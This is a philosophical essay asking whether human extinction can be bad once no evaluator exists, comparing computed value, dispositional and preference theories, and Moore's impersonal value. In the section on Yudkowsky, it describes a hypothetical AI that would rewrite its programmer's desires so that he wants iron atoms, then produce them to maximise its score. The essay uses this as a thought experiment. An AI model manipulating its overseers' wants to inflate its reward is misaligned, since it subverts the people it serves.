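# Can human extinction be bad if no one is left to judge it? Computed value and impersonal value

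## The argument that extinction cannot be bad once no one is left

Human extinction is the permanent end of the species *Homo sapiens*. Philosophers largely neglected its ethics until recently, as Finneron-Burns remarks in *‘Humanity’*, and many who did consider it assumed that extinction would be bad and moved straight to how to prevent it. Others have asked whether it would be bad, and if so why. That question belongs partly to ethics, which studies what is good and bad, and partly to metaethics, which studies what goodness and badness are. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, is also relevant because it describes what it means for an agent to rank possible futures, including those in which the agent no longer exists.

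One doubt about the badness of extinction starts from a common thought about value: things are good or bad because somebody judges them so. If that is right, a universe with nobody left to judge might seem to lie outside good and bad altogether. Two terms make the doubt precise. An *evaluator* is a being or procedure that ranks or scores outcomes. An *outcome* is a complete way the world's history could go, including whatever happens after any given agent is gone. The argument then runs:

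1. An outcome is bad only if some evaluator finds it bad.
2. After human extinction without successors, there is no evaluator.
3. So the outcome in which humanity dies out without successors is not bad.

The argument concludes only that extinction is not bad, which does not mean that it is good. Replacing "bad" with "good" throughout gives an equally strong argument that extinction is not good either. The argument therefore does not support a misanthrope who would welcome an empty planet.

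### Dying out and having died out

Premise 2 concerns the time after the last death, so the argument does not apply to the process of dying out. If a war or plague killed everyone, the people who feared it and suffered in it would be evaluators. We therefore need to distinguish going extinct (the process) from being extinct (the condition that follows). In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) described a case that separates them. The people now alive come to no harm, they die off in due course, and the world empties. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day," he wrote, and still the species would be gone. Someone who finds this bad, and not just because of the last generation's gloom, is objecting to being extinct.

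It is hard to say who would bear that loss, since, as Schell observed, the living will be dead and the unborn cannot weep over a chance to exist that they never had. He also argued that the usual standards of worth cannot measure the worth of mankind as a whole, because each one assumes that mankind exists. Usefulness presupposes people to whom things are useful, justice a society, and beauty and truth minds that can take them in. Extinction would leave "a judgment without a judge to pass it", which he called an impossibility.

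This is close to premises 1 and 2, but Schell did not conclude that extinction does not matter, as step 3 seems to suggest. He denied that anyone can call the end of the world bad "in any simple or unqualified sense", because he thought mankind is the source of good and evil and so is not itself an instance of either. But he also held that nothing could justify extinguishing mankind. He understood ethics as service to the human community, and an act that annihilates the community cannot serve it. So a writer can accept much of the argument and still think causing extinction is forbidden, because whether something is bad and whether it is wrong are separate questions, and the three steps above concern only the first.

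### May's objection and his reply

In his New York Times essay *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May (2018) set aside the experience of going extinct and asked only about a planet that no longer contained human beings. He answered that their disappearance would be a tragedy because art, science and a certain kind of wonder would be lost, but that it might also be a good thing because human beings inflict so much suffering on animals. He then considered two distinct versions of an objection to the claim that it would be a tragedy.

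In the first version of the objection, the end of art and science would be no loss, because there would be no one *for whom* it was a loss. This depends on the difference between "good" and "good for". Something is good for a being when it benefits that being, and bad for a being when it harms it. People also call things good without naming a beneficiary, as when they say that a world with music is better than a silent one. This second kind of goodness, if it exists, is *impersonal value*. May replied that the objection misunderstands why people care about art and science. People find these practices worthwhile and are drawn to them by their goodness, so the end of the practices would be a loss to the world.

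That reply is rather quick, because the fact that people *find* music good does not show that its absence would be a loss to a world without people. According to the second version of the objection, it would be a loss only from a human viewpoint, and that viewpoint would be gone. "This is true," May wrote, but he added that the whole discussion takes place from a human viewpoint. He argued that nobody can ask whether extinction would be a tragedy without a framework of norms, and that the framework in use belongs to human beings.

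So the objector is right that the judgement needs a judge, and May answers that whoever is now asking is that judge. But this makes the "loss to the world" a loss as human beings measure it today, and someone may doubt whether that amounts to badness or just reports what the speakers care about. In a later book, May described the loss more guardedly, as one of "much of what humans value and only humans can create" (reproduced in Delight Springs' blog post *Should We Go Extinct?*, 2026).

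May also asks "for whom" when he discusses people rather than art. He considers whether those now alive should end their lives if extinction might be a good thing. He thinks the cases differ, because the living have much to lose by dying, whereas people who are never born have no lives to sacrifice. This is consistent, because suffering requires someone who suffers, while on May's view something worthwhile can be lost even if the loss falls on no one. But it means that his case for calling extinction a tragedy rests on the practices that would be lost, and hardly at all on the people who would have enjoyed them.

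### Where the evaluator has to be

May and his objector disagree because premise 1 is ambiguous about where the evaluator must be. On an *internal* reading, the evaluator must exist inside the state it judges, while on an *external* reading, it may judge that state from another time or another possible world.

On the internal reading, the argument is valid. If only residents of a state can make it bad, and the state after extinction has no residents, then that state is not bad. On the external reading, the conclusion does not follow, because people who live before extinction can find the outcome bad, and many do now. This removes an obstacle for May's side but does not show that extinction is bad, since Premise 1 gives only a necessary condition for badness ("only if"). Evaluators also disagree, since some people would be glad to see humanity go extinct, and the external reading by itself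 does not determine whose judgment counts.

Schell gave the best reason for the internal reading. When people try to picture the loss, he wrote, they tend to imagine some god or extraterrestrial looking down on the ruined planet and regretting it. They have then "covertly manufactured a survivor" and are no longer thinking about extinction. This is a good warning for anyone whose sense that extinction is bad depends on imagining a mourner. It does not obviously apply to May, whose judge is a person alive in 2018 rather than an imagined survivor.

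Suppose the last human being could arrange for every forest on Earth to burn an hour after her death, with no animals left to mind. On the internal reading, nothing about the burnt forests can be bad. Anyone who thinks that what would happen to the forests gives her a reason not to start the fire, apart from what starting it would do to her character, has given up the internal reading.

Another awkward consequence of that reading is that the more complete the destruction, the less there is to object to in its aftermath. If a catastrophe leaves one survivor who finds the aftermath dreadful, the aftermath can be bad, but it cannot be if the catastrophe kills that person too. Schell noticed the same feature of genocide and drew the opposite conclusion. When an entire people dies, most of those who would have mourned the victims or brought the killers to justice die with them, and he thought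 that destroying this power to respond is what makes such an evil radical. A defender of the internal reading can consistently answer that the killing was as bad as anything could be and that only the aftermath cannot be judged bad, but this answer relies heavily on the distinction between going extinct and being extinct.

Schell also replied that the living register the loss beforehand, because the prospect of extinction diminishes their lives. This is plausible, but it would give no reason to regret an extinction that nobody foresaw. Even when people do foresee it, this harm occurs in the years before the extinction.

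### An empty stretch of history and an empty history

Premise 2 also contains a mistake. It is about the time *after* extinction, while premise 1 and the conclusion are about an outcome, which is a whole history. A history that ends in human extinction includes billions of evaluators, who live before the extinction.

An *agentless period* is a stretch of history with no agents in it, in a world where agents exist at some other time. An *agentless world* is a whole history in which no agent ever exists. Extinction that takes every agent produces an agentless period, but it cannot produce an agentless world, because the agents who went extinct were part of that world's history.

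A defender can repair the slip by rewriting premise 1 to cover periods, so that a period is bad only if some evaluator living in it finds it bad. The repaired argument is valid, but its conclusion is only that the empty period is not bad. It does not follow that the history containing that period is not bad. A history might be worse for stopping early even if no part of it is bad on its own, much as a novel can be worse for ending at chapter three even though nothing is wrong with the blank pages that follow.

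The distinction also divides the external reading into two kinds of judgement. An evaluator of an agentless period judges one time from another, as people do when they make wills. An evaluator of an agentless world judges a possible history in which it never exists. Someone could accept judgement across time but reject judgement across possible worlds. The claim that extinction is bad requires only judgement across time, provided the evaluator is judging the actual future of a world that already has people in it.

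### Bad, worse, and valuable for its own sake

The argument's conclusion is that extinction is not *bad*, but people often want to know whether it would be *worse than* survival. One outcome can be worse than another without being bad, as a pleasant holiday can be worse than a splendid one. So a person could accept step 3 and still rank extinction below a future in which people flourish, provided that an outcome with nobody in it can be ranked at all.

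May's verdict depends on a comparison of this kind. In a paragraph included in the Gulf News reprint of his essay, *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, he considers the view that extinction would be both a tragedy and bad overall, because human achievements outweigh the harm to animals. He asks in reply how many innocent people it would be right to sacrifice to save the works of Shakespeare, and thinks even one would be too many. If art weighs so little against human lives, he reasons, it cannot outweigh the suffering of animals on the present scale, unless there is a profound moral gap between them and us. Whether or not one accepts his weighting, May uses "tragedy" to mean a real loss, and extinction could involve such a loss and still be better overall.

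The last pair of terms is final and instrumental value. Something has instrumental value as a means to something else. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, counts a thing as having *final* value if it is valuable for its own sake, independently of its instrumental value for anyone. All sides can accept that a painting in a museum no one will ever enter again is useless to human beings. The dispute is over whether the painting, or the species that painted it, has final value.

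Premise 1 ties all badness (and, by parity, all goodness) to evaluators, but it does not rule out final value. KBJ (2008), in *J. Baird Callicott on Value*, a blog post about the environmental philosopher, separates the question of whether value comes from subjects or from the world outside them from the question of whether a thing has value for its own sake or as a means. Callicott himself claimed that if people can value other people for their own sake, they can value land in the same way. On such a view, the land has value for its own sake, even though that value comes from the valuer.

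### Who might be left

Premise 2 is less secure than it looks, because human extinction, the end of all agents and the end of all sentient life (all life that can feel) are different things. May writes about human extinction, and his suggestion that the world might be better off relies on animals surviving. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, considers the wider case, an end to human "and perhaps all sentient life".

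Whether animals are evaluators depends on what an evaluator must be able to rank. Animals plainly prefer some things to others, and even Schell, who insisted that worth is worth for human beings, allowed that they share many human needs and desires. If an evaluator only has to rank the states it can be in, then a planet with foxes has evaluators, and premise 2 is false of that planet. If it has to rank whole histories, foxes probably do not qualify. Schell notes, for example, that the last passenger pigeon had no way of knowing it was the last. In either case, it does not follow that animals would find the absence of humans *bad*, as premise 1 requires, since most of them might do rather well without us.

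Benzoni (2009), in *The Moral Worth of Creatures*, gives a more radical, metaphysical answer. He accepts Callicott's demand that value requires a valuer, and also the demand of another environmental philosopher, Holmes Rolston, that intrinsic value should not depend on human valuation. He reconciles them by holding that individual creatures at every level of reality, including non-conscious ones, are subjects of experience. If that were so, subjects would remain after every conscious being had died, and there would never be the period without subjects that the argument assumes. Few readers will accept this metaphysics just to escape premise 2.

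What counts as extinction "without successors" depends on what counts as humanity. According to Finneron-Burns, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on risks to humanity's survival, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish while humanity carried on in other bodies. She also describes the reverse, a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. The species would survive, and its members would presumably still feel pain and prefer comfort, but no one could miss the music or the science.

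The forum post *Unpicking Extinction* describes Bostrom's "uninhabited society", which is technologically advanced and full of complex structures but contains no being that is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. The post asks what exactly would be bad about such a society, and for whom. Its machines might well run procedures that rank and score outcomes. If so, those procedures would be evaluators by the definition above, and premise 2 would be false there, even though nothing in that world could be good or bad for anyone.

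## Value as something an evaluator computes

On the external reading of premise 1, a person alive today can find the centuries after extinction bad, although she will not live to see them. This is easy to understand if value is understood as *computed value*, meaning that someone who calls an outcome good or bad is giving the result of applying a standard to it, much as a diving judge reaches a mark by applying the rules to a dive. This account keeps the argument's starting point, that nothing is good or bad except by some evaluator's standard.

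### Scoring a future from outside it

V(e, w) is the score that evaluator e's standard gives to outcome w. The two inputs can vary independently, so we can compare how different evaluators regard one future or how one evaluator ranks several. The notation doesn't require e to exist in w. Someone could stipulate that V(e, w) is undefined unless e exists in w, but that would be an extra premise and would need its own defence.

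Other calculations don't have this restriction. An astronomer can calculate today how bright the sun will be in five billion years, when there will presumably be no astronomers. Someone has to do the calculation at some time and place, but that doesn't limit which times and places the result can be about.

Suppose Ruth and Tom are comparing three ways the next thousand years could go. Humanity might flourish, it might survive in misery, or everyone might die painlessly next week and leave no successors. Ruth adds up the happiness of all the people who live during the thousand years and subtracts their suffering. Tom does the same sum but takes off 90 points if nobody is left to carry on music, science and the like, which is a crude version of the loss that May described. Let the sums come to 80 for flourishing, −60 for misery and (ignoring the final week) 0 for extinction. Then the scores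 are:

| Evaluator | Flourishing | Misery | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 | −60 | 0 |
| Tom | 80 | −60 | −90 |

Ruth would rather humanity died out than lived in misery, and Tom would not. But each gives extinction today a definite score, computed in the same way as their other scores. Ruth's 0 is the total she gets when there is nobody to include in her sum. Whether 0 is the right score for an empty outcome is a separate question. The exact figures do not matter here, though decision theorists give such numbers a stricter meaning, as representations of an agent's preferences. If Ruth and Tom die with everyone else, the results of these calculations will still be the same five hundred years from now, even though nobody will be there to do them.

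Extinction would have no score only if the evaluator depended on the outcome. Let r(w) be the standard of whoever is alive in the part of w being judged, so that the value is V(r(w), w). This formula gives a number for flourishing and for misery. In the empty centuries nobody is alive, so r(w) is undefined and the formula has no value, just as an empty room has no oldest person whose age we could give. The argument that extinction cannot be bad depends on V(r(w), w), whereas Ruth and Tom were using V(e, w) with e held fixed.

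### Standards that do not mention their owners

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, explained how people confuse functions of this kind in *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008). His example comes from old pulp magazines, whose covers showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist, whom Yudkowsky calls Fred, assumes that the monster will find her attractive because she *is* attractive. Fred treats attractiveness as a function of the woman alone, but it is a function of both the woman and the admirer.

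Yudkowsky added that there is an equally valid way of speaking about attractiveness. This matters because the two-input function might seem to help the argument about extinction, since it suggests that there is no attractiveness without an admirer. The other way of speaking uses a technique that programmers call *currying*, in which giving a two-input function just one of its inputs produces a new function that needs only the other. For example, giving "plus" the number 2 produces a function that adds 2 to anything. Giving the attractiveness function Fred produces a rule about curves, skin texture, clothing and so on, which "need make no mention of Fred". It is a fact about Fred that he uses this rule, but the woman's score of 5 on it is a fact about her. The monster uses another rule, on which she scores 0.01, and Fred and the monster can agree about both numbers.

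Ruth's standard, which is to add up happiness and subtract suffering, also doesn't refer to Ruth. Extinction would still score 0 by that standard after her death, whether someone else applied it or nobody did. Yudkowsky was not writing about extinction, but the application seems straightforward.

Yudkowsky argued in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) that moral words already work in this curried way. The philosopher Toby Ord had summarized his position as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary and explained why by imagining an AI built to do what its programmer wants. The AI gives 20 points to a world where the programmer weakly desires X and twenty units of X exist, and 60 points to a world where he strongly desires Y and thirty units of Y exist. It gives no points to a world that contains one of these things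 while he desires the other. If X is hard to obtain, the AI's best plan is to alter the programmer so that he strongly wants something plentiful and stable, such as iron atoms, and then make a lot of it. Capping the score would not help, because the AI could still raise its expected score by making him want whatever it could supply most reliably.

Yudkowsky argued that people do not judge a future good just because it contains a desire and the thing desired. If they did, they would be glad to have someone alter them to want something easy to get. One commenter doubted this and pointed to people who study ascetic philosophies to want less. Another replied that ascetics change only what they want as a means, not their deepest aims. That may be true of many ascetics, though the commenter admitted it would be hard to test.

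The same post compares two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first calculates the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" The second calculates the answer to "What does this calculator output when you press those keys?", so any number it displays is automatically correct. Yudkowsky held that people resemble the first. When they ask what is right, they are asking something like what will save their friends from harm, or how everyone can have more fun, along with a thousand other things they could not list, rather than asking what they will decide.

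If we smash both calculators, the sum of 2 and 3 is still 5, but the question of what the self-referring calculator outputs no longer has an answer. If moral questions are like the question the ordinary calculator answers, they still have answers after everyone who asks them is gone.

Ord was not satisfied and asked where each person's question is supposed to come from. He also asked whether someone whose preferences change meant something different by "should" before and after the change, or was mistaken at one of those times. Yudkowsky's view needs an answer, because "fixed" has to mean fixed as of some date. The choice of date matters less for the argument about extinction, since any proposed date falls before the last death and so gives an evaluator a standard to apply.

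### Whose dispositions?

Yudkowsky left the contents of the standard largely unspecified. The philosopher David Lewis made a more systematic proposal in *Dispositional theories of value*, a 1989 symposium paper. Roughly, he held that values are what we are disposed to value. More precisely, something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis noted that this leaves several questions open, including what sort of attitude valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

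A disposition is a tendency that something can have without showing it. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. So on a dispositional theory, a thing can have value while nobody is thinking about it. Whether it can have value when nobody *exists* depends on a choice that the definition leaves open.

Suppose we want to know what is valuable in another possible world. We could consult the dispositions of the people in that world, or apply our own actual dispositions to what that world contains. These two methods correspond to the formulas V(r(w), w) and V(a, w) respectively, where a is the standard that our actual dispositions supply.

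The two methods give the same results for the world as it is now, because the dispositions found here are ours. They differ over a world whose people would value cruelty even under ideal conditions. If the standard varies with the dispositions found in each world, cruelty is a value in that world. If it is fixed to our actual dispositions, cruelty is as bad there as it is here. The methods also differ over a world in which nobody ever lives. By a varying standard, nothing in that world is good or bad, because there are no dispositions to set the standard, but a fixed standard can be applied to it as to any other world.

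A world in which humans go extinct still contains the people who lived before the extinction, so even a standard that varies between possible worlds can use our dispositions to evaluate what happens afterward. The years after extinction would lack value only if the standard varied over time within a world, so that events in a given century could be good or bad only because of attitudes held in that century. This is a stronger claim, and it has strange implications. If everyone fell into a dreamless coma for a year, and their attitudes lapsed with their consciousness, nothing that happened that year could be bad, even a flood that destroyed every city they would wake up to.

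### Wanting the forest and getting what one wants

The same choice appears in the theory of preferences. Preference utilitarianism holds that we should promote what is valuable for its own sake, and that what is valuable in this way depends on what people prefer. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, distinguished two versions of this view. Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, a shorter Swedish essay drawn from the joint paper, illustrates the difference with a rainforest that people want to preserve for its own sake. On the *satisfaction view*, which Österberg defended, the value lies in people getting what they want. On the *object view*, the valuable thing is the forest's survival itself, given that people want it. Rabinowicz favoured this view, on the condition that preference utilitarianism is reasonable at all.

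As long as people want the forest to survive, they get what they want exactly when it does survive, so the two versions are hard to tell apart. They separate when the preference disappears. Suppose that people today want the forest to survive whatever anyone later feels about it, and count only the preferences that later people have:

| Future | Satisfaction view | Object view |
|---|---|---|
| The forest survives and people want it to | Valuable | Valuable |
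| The forest survives and people no longer care | Not valuable | Valuable |
| The forest survives and nobody is left | Not valuable | Valuable |

On the satisfaction view, a future must contain both a preference and the thing preferred, so a future without preferrers has no value of this kind. On the object view, it need only contain the forest, because the preference that gives the forest its value exists today. In their review of the joint paper, McNaughton and Garrard (1996) wrote that on the object view "a world in which there are no preferences to satisfy can be valuable". They noted that a rainforest is an imperfect example, since its animals have preferences too, and suggested a preference for a world with no sentient beings as the limiting case.

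So of the two views, only the satisfaction view removes preference-based value from a future without preferrers, and it may not remove all of it. If Tom wants the forest to outlast humanity and it does, the same history contains both his wish and, a few centuries later, its fulfilment. A satisfaction theorist who counts the wishes of the dead can say that something of value came about after extinction, and can also regret that extinction frustrated everyone who wanted humanity to continue. But no new preferences form after extinction, and a theorist who requires the wish and its fulfilment to exist at the same time will find no preference-based value there.

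Most of the good reasons to prefer the object view have nothing to do with extinction. In one of Rabinowicz's examples, a person wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity. She wants to understand it, not to understand it *provided that she wants to*. She may not care that one of her desires has been satisfied, so a theory that places all the value in that fact leaves out what she wanted. Rabinowicz also adapted a point from Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and moral philosopher. If people cared only about satisfying their preferences, they would have no preferences to satisfy. The satisfaction view therefore relies on people wanting particular things for their own sake, while denying that those things are valuable for their own sake. It is also hard to see why getting what we want should matter if everything we want is worthless.

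On a literal satisfaction view, we should replace a desire that is hard to satisfy with an easier one, as Yudkowsky's machine would. Rabinowicz accepted that many people give some weight to getting what they want for its own sake, but he objected to treating this as the only value.

On the object view, however, not everything we value now would still have value in a world without people. Garcia and Green Werkmäster (2018), in *Subjectivism and the Framework of Constitutive Grounds*, repeat the philosopher Fritzson's observation that we may not favour an abundance of ice cream in worlds where nobody likes it. Many of our preferences are probably like this. Few people who love concerts want machines to go on performing Schubert to empty halls. The value of a future without people therefore depends on which of our present preferences come with the condition that someone is there to enjoy the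 result. A preference for the forest need not have this condition, and a preference that humanity should continue plainly does not, as it would make little sense to want humanity to continue only if there are people around.

In their review of the joint paper, McNaughton and Garrard denied that the object view is a form of utilitarianism. In the other review, van Roojen (1996) doubted it too, though he thought that a version not tied to our actual preferences might qualify. He pointed out that utilitarians care about how well people's lives go, whereas on the object view we should bring about what *we* prefer even among people who would prefer something else, which could leave them worse off. That seems right, but it is an objection only to calling the view utilitarian. It does explain why the satisfaction view attracts someone who already thinks that all value is a matter of how well lives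 go. Such a person has a reason to find no value in an empty future, but that reason is her view about welfare, not the absence of evaluators.

### What gives a thing value, and what it is valued for

Rabinowicz's essay reports a good objection from Sven Danielsson. On the object view, the forest would be valuable even if nobody had ever cared about it, so it is unclear in what sense its value depends on preferences. Normally, if one thing depends on another, changing the second can change the first.

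Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003), in *Subjectivism and Objectivism*, distinguishes two ways in which value can depend on something. According to subjectivists, the *Mona Lisa* is valuable because someone favours it. This attitude *constitutes* the value, so without it there would be no value. But people favour the painting *for* its colours, composition and other features, and with other colours it might not have been valuable. Its value *supervenes* on these features, so a perfect copy would have the same value. The attitude explains why there is any value at all, while the features explain why the painting has it and a blank canvas does not. A subjectivist therefore need not count being admired among the painting's merits.

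Rabinowicz compares value to the legality of a chess move. A rook on a1 may take a queen on a7 because the squares between them are clear, which is a fact about the board, but there are legal moves only because players have adopted a convention. Danielsson replied that the move might have been illegal under a different convention, whereas on the object view value does not change when preferences do. Krister Bykvist then offered a better comparison. Rabinowicz's umbrella is a metre long, and a human convention settles how long a metre is. If people had used "a metre" for a longer length, they would have said that the umbrella was shorter than a metre, but its length would have been the same. In the same way, our actual preferences settle what counts as valuable, and we then apply the result to worlds where people have other preferences or none. Value does depend on preferences, in that different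 starting preferences would have given a different list of valuable things.

There is still the question of whether value can outlast the attitude that constitutes it. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes a "Coexistent view", on which it cannot. If that view is correct, all value ends when the last person dies, which supports the argument from section one. He contrasts it with a view on which things are "valuable until further notice", meaning until the person who values them changes her mind. On this second view, extinction does not cancel any value, because people who have died can no longer change their minds.

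He doubts that the Coexistent view fits with the idea that value supervenes on an object's features. Two forests could be exactly alike, though one exists the day before the last person dies and the other the day after. Calling only the first valuable, because someone is still there to favour it, treats being favoured as one of the things that make a forest good. Someone can take that position, but then she really values forests *that people favour*, and most of us do not seem to value forests in that way. We also often have attitudes about times when we will no longer hold them. Rønnow-Rasmussen's example is a person who prefers now that nobody should use every possible means to keep him alive when he is old, although he expects that by then he may well want to go on living.

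He also considers a detached observer who looks at every possible world from outside and treats only the attitudes within a world as constituting value there. This observer would find no value in a world without agents, but has no reason to treat a period without agents as impossible to assess unless he also accepts the Coexistent view.

### Why this evaluator and not another?

Ruth gives extinction 0, Tom gives it −90, and a third person might give it 50. If value is whatever an evaluator's standard returns, someone has to say whose standard counts, and any choice may look arbitrary. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for dispositional theories. These theories define value by a response that things would produce in *us*, and we may not all respond alike.

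One reply is that evaluators would agree if they reasoned properly. Smith (1989) said that an act is right when the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid moral principles. His example of such a principle is that if I can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is to that extent desirable. If principles like this are requirements of reason, all rational evaluators will share the desires that settle what is right, and there is no arbitrary choice to make. Smith admitted that there may be no such principles, in which case we would have to say that moral judgements are false or fall back on a relativistic theory.

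Rabinowicz gives a less ambitious reply. He concedes that he cannot justify giving our actual preferences priority over those that merely possible people would have, but he points out that everyone already gives the actual this kind of priority. Nobody is troubled by the terrible suffering in merely possible worlds, and he sees no more reason to adopt the points of view of people who do not exist. Van Roojen thought this reply did not go far enough. If idealised evaluators would all agree, he argued, we do not need to single out the actual ones, and if they would not, we should accept relativism.

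van Roojen's dilemma is hard to escape, but it does not help the original argument. The arbitrariness, if there is any, affects which score extinction gets and not whether it gets one. It also applies just as much to torture. Someone who concludes from the disagreement between Ruth and Tom that extinction is not bad should conclude, from the existence of sadists, that cruelty is not bad either.

### If everyone welcomed the end

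Suppose a government drugs the water supply so that people long for humanity to die out, and then it does. If value follows the attitudes of the people concerned, the drug has changed extinction from bad to good. That seems absurd, and the case is essentially the same as Yudkowsky's iron atoms.

Fixing the standard is supposed to prevent this. Garcia and Green Werkmäster say that because we favour knowledge in our world, knowledge is valuable in whatever world it is found. Likewise, if we now disfavour extinction, even when its victims have been drugged into welcoming it, then extinction is bad in a future where that has happened too.

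This works as long as the drugged people are merely possible. But if the government actually drugs the water in, say, 2090, those people are as actual as we are, and a standard fixed to "actual attitudes" has to include theirs. The theorist must therefore also fix the standard to a time, which raises Ord's question again, or count only the attitudes people would have under good conditions, which presumably exclude drugs in the water.

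Even well-informed people, after careful and undrugged reflection, might favour extinction because of what human beings do to animals. Garcia and Green Werkmäster acknowledge a similar worry, that values will differ from what we assume if our actual or idealised attitudes do. A defender of computed value has to accept that extinction would then be good by our standard. Objectivists will regard that as a refutation. But their objection assumes that evaluators can make extinction good, which the original argument ruled out by treating an outcome without evaluators as neither good nor bad.

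### Is the score only a fact about the scorer?

The last objection is that "extinction scores −90 for Tom" is a fact about Tom rather than about extinction, just as his dislike of coriander is a fact about him.

It is true that Tom's use of his own standard rather than Ruth's is a fact about Tom. But once the standard is chosen, the score depends on the outcome, just as the umbrella's length is a fact about the umbrella even though people chose the unit. If a few thousand musicians survived, the score would change even though Tom had not. *2-Place and 1-Place Words* points out that everyone can agree on what the woman on the magazine cover scores by Fred's rule, including people who would never use it.

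But a person who longs for extinction can agree that it scores −90 on Tom's standard and feel no regret, just as the monster can accept the woman's 5 and remain unmoved. Someone who says that extinction would be *bad* usually means that people have a reason to prevent it and that anyone who welcomes it is making a mistake, not just that it scores poorly on one of many available rules. A commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's theory. He agreed that whether an action is good according to a given set of concerns is an objective matter, but said that nothing shows one set to be more correct than another except the standards contained in those sets.

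Yudkowsky's answer is that when we use the word "right", we already refer to our own set of concerns, so calling extinction bad requires no further standard. This will satisfy someone who thinks moral language could not do more than that, but not someone who thinks extinction would be bad whatever standard anyone had used, including her own. V(e, w) does not describe the kind of badness she believes in, because that badness does not depend on an evaluator e.

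## Impersonal value: whether a world can be good or bad for no one

For her to be right, a world would have to be bad even though it contained no one for it to be bad for. Philosophers have argued for well over a century about whether a world can be good or bad in this way, starting with examples about scenery.

### Two worlds nobody will ever see

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered the lasting things that people call good. Apart from qualities of human beings, he found none that seemed good without any relation to consciousness or feeling. People call landscapes good for their beauty, but he thought nobody would consider it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. When people call beauty objective, he wrote, they usually mean that some standard of beauty is valid for all minds, not that beauty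 exists without relation to any mind. He accepted that someone can devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking about who will look at them, but he didn't think this showed that they would be worth making if nobody could ever look at them.

G. E. Moore replied to Sidgwick in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked readers to imagine a world as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest world they could, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either, or ever could. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we ought to produce it rather than the other if we could. He admitted that we will almost certainly never have that choice, and that in any real decision something about conscious beings ought to come ahead of mere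 beauty. But one imaginable case was enough for his argument. If beauty is better than ugliness where nobody can see either, then something outside human existence matters for its own sake, and Sidgwick was wrong to rule that out.

Moore's example has two weaknesses. Moore excluded human spectators, but Sidgwick's claim was about consciousness of any kind, so a fair test has to remove animals such as birds too. The heap of filth also biases the comparison, because Moore filled it with whatever is most disgusting *to us*, and a reader who recoils from it may be recoiling from the thought of standing in it. Suppose we instead compare two sterile planets, one with rings and coloured ice and the other covered in even grey gravel. Many people would still prefer the first, but probably with much less conviction.

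Even if we accept Moore's verdict, it doesn't support the view that extinction is bad. His beautiful world resembles the Earth a few centuries after a painless extinction, with the sea, the trees and the sunsets still there. If he was right, that Earth would have some goodness in it. This would conflict with the view that an empty planet can be neither good nor bad, but the case for regretting extinction would still have to come from what the planet lacked.

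### What the isolation test assumes

In a later chapter, *The Ideal*, Moore turned the thought behind his two worlds into a general method. He wrote that to find out whether a thing is good in itself, we should imagine it existing in absolute isolation and ask whether we would still judge its existence to be good. To find out how good it is, we compare it with other things imagined in the same way.

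Moore designed this *isolation test* to catch two mistakes. One is to treat a mere means as good in itself because we can't do without it. A universe that contained only banknotes would be worthless. The other is to suppose that if one part of a whole is worthless alone, all the value of the whole must lie in the remaining parts. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, which he called the principle of organic unities. In his example, the emotion that Beethoven's Fifth Symphony excites would presumably have very little value if it came with no awareness of the notes, yet hearing the notes with that emotion has great value.

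The test assumes that we can imagine a thing in isolation without adding a spectator. Schell's warning about the survivor we imagine without noticing applies here, but only to a spectator inside the imagined world. Moore's reader judges that world from outside, as Ruth and Tom judged the empty centuries. Still, some items on Moore's list are hard to picture without a viewpoint. For example, a sunset without any viewpoint on the ground is a planet turning while light scatters in its air.

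A more contested assumption is that a thing's value in itself depends only on its intrinsic properties, the ones it has apart from its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) treats this as one of Moore's innovations. Earlier writers had talked as if relations could make a difference, so that a pleasure could be worse because a wicked person felt it. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, argues that the innovation was a mistake. In one of his examples, which comes from Derek Parfit, a man works to preserve Venice, and after his death Venice survives because of his efforts. Parfit suggested that this makes the man's life better than if Venice had been destroyed. But if we consider the life in isolation, we leave out the connection with Venice that was supposed to improve it.

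Rarity is an even stranger case. People value rare species partly for their rarity, which depends on how few other members there are. The test is supposed to remove a sparrow's relations to other things, but imagining a single sparrow alone in the universe makes it the rarest possible bird, which no actual sparrow is.

To apply the test to the centuries after extinction, we imagine them as a universe to themselves, with no connection to the people who came before. This turns an agentless period into an agentless world. A ruined library that holds the last copy of what people wrote is then considered only as marked paper in a damp building. Anyone who thinks the library's connection to those people affects its value will reject the result of the test.

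Moore's way out was to isolate the whole history instead of the aftermath and credit any extra value to the whole. Suppose Venice is worth 5, the man's life is worth 5, and his having saved the city adds another 5. We can add this to the life, making it worth 10, or leave the life at 5 and add the extra 5 to the whole made up of the life, the city and the link between them. Either way the total is 15. Hurka points out that the two ways of counting can always agree about the total, so his complaint is that Moore's way sometimes puts the value in the wrong place. In the Venice case, the man's life seems better.

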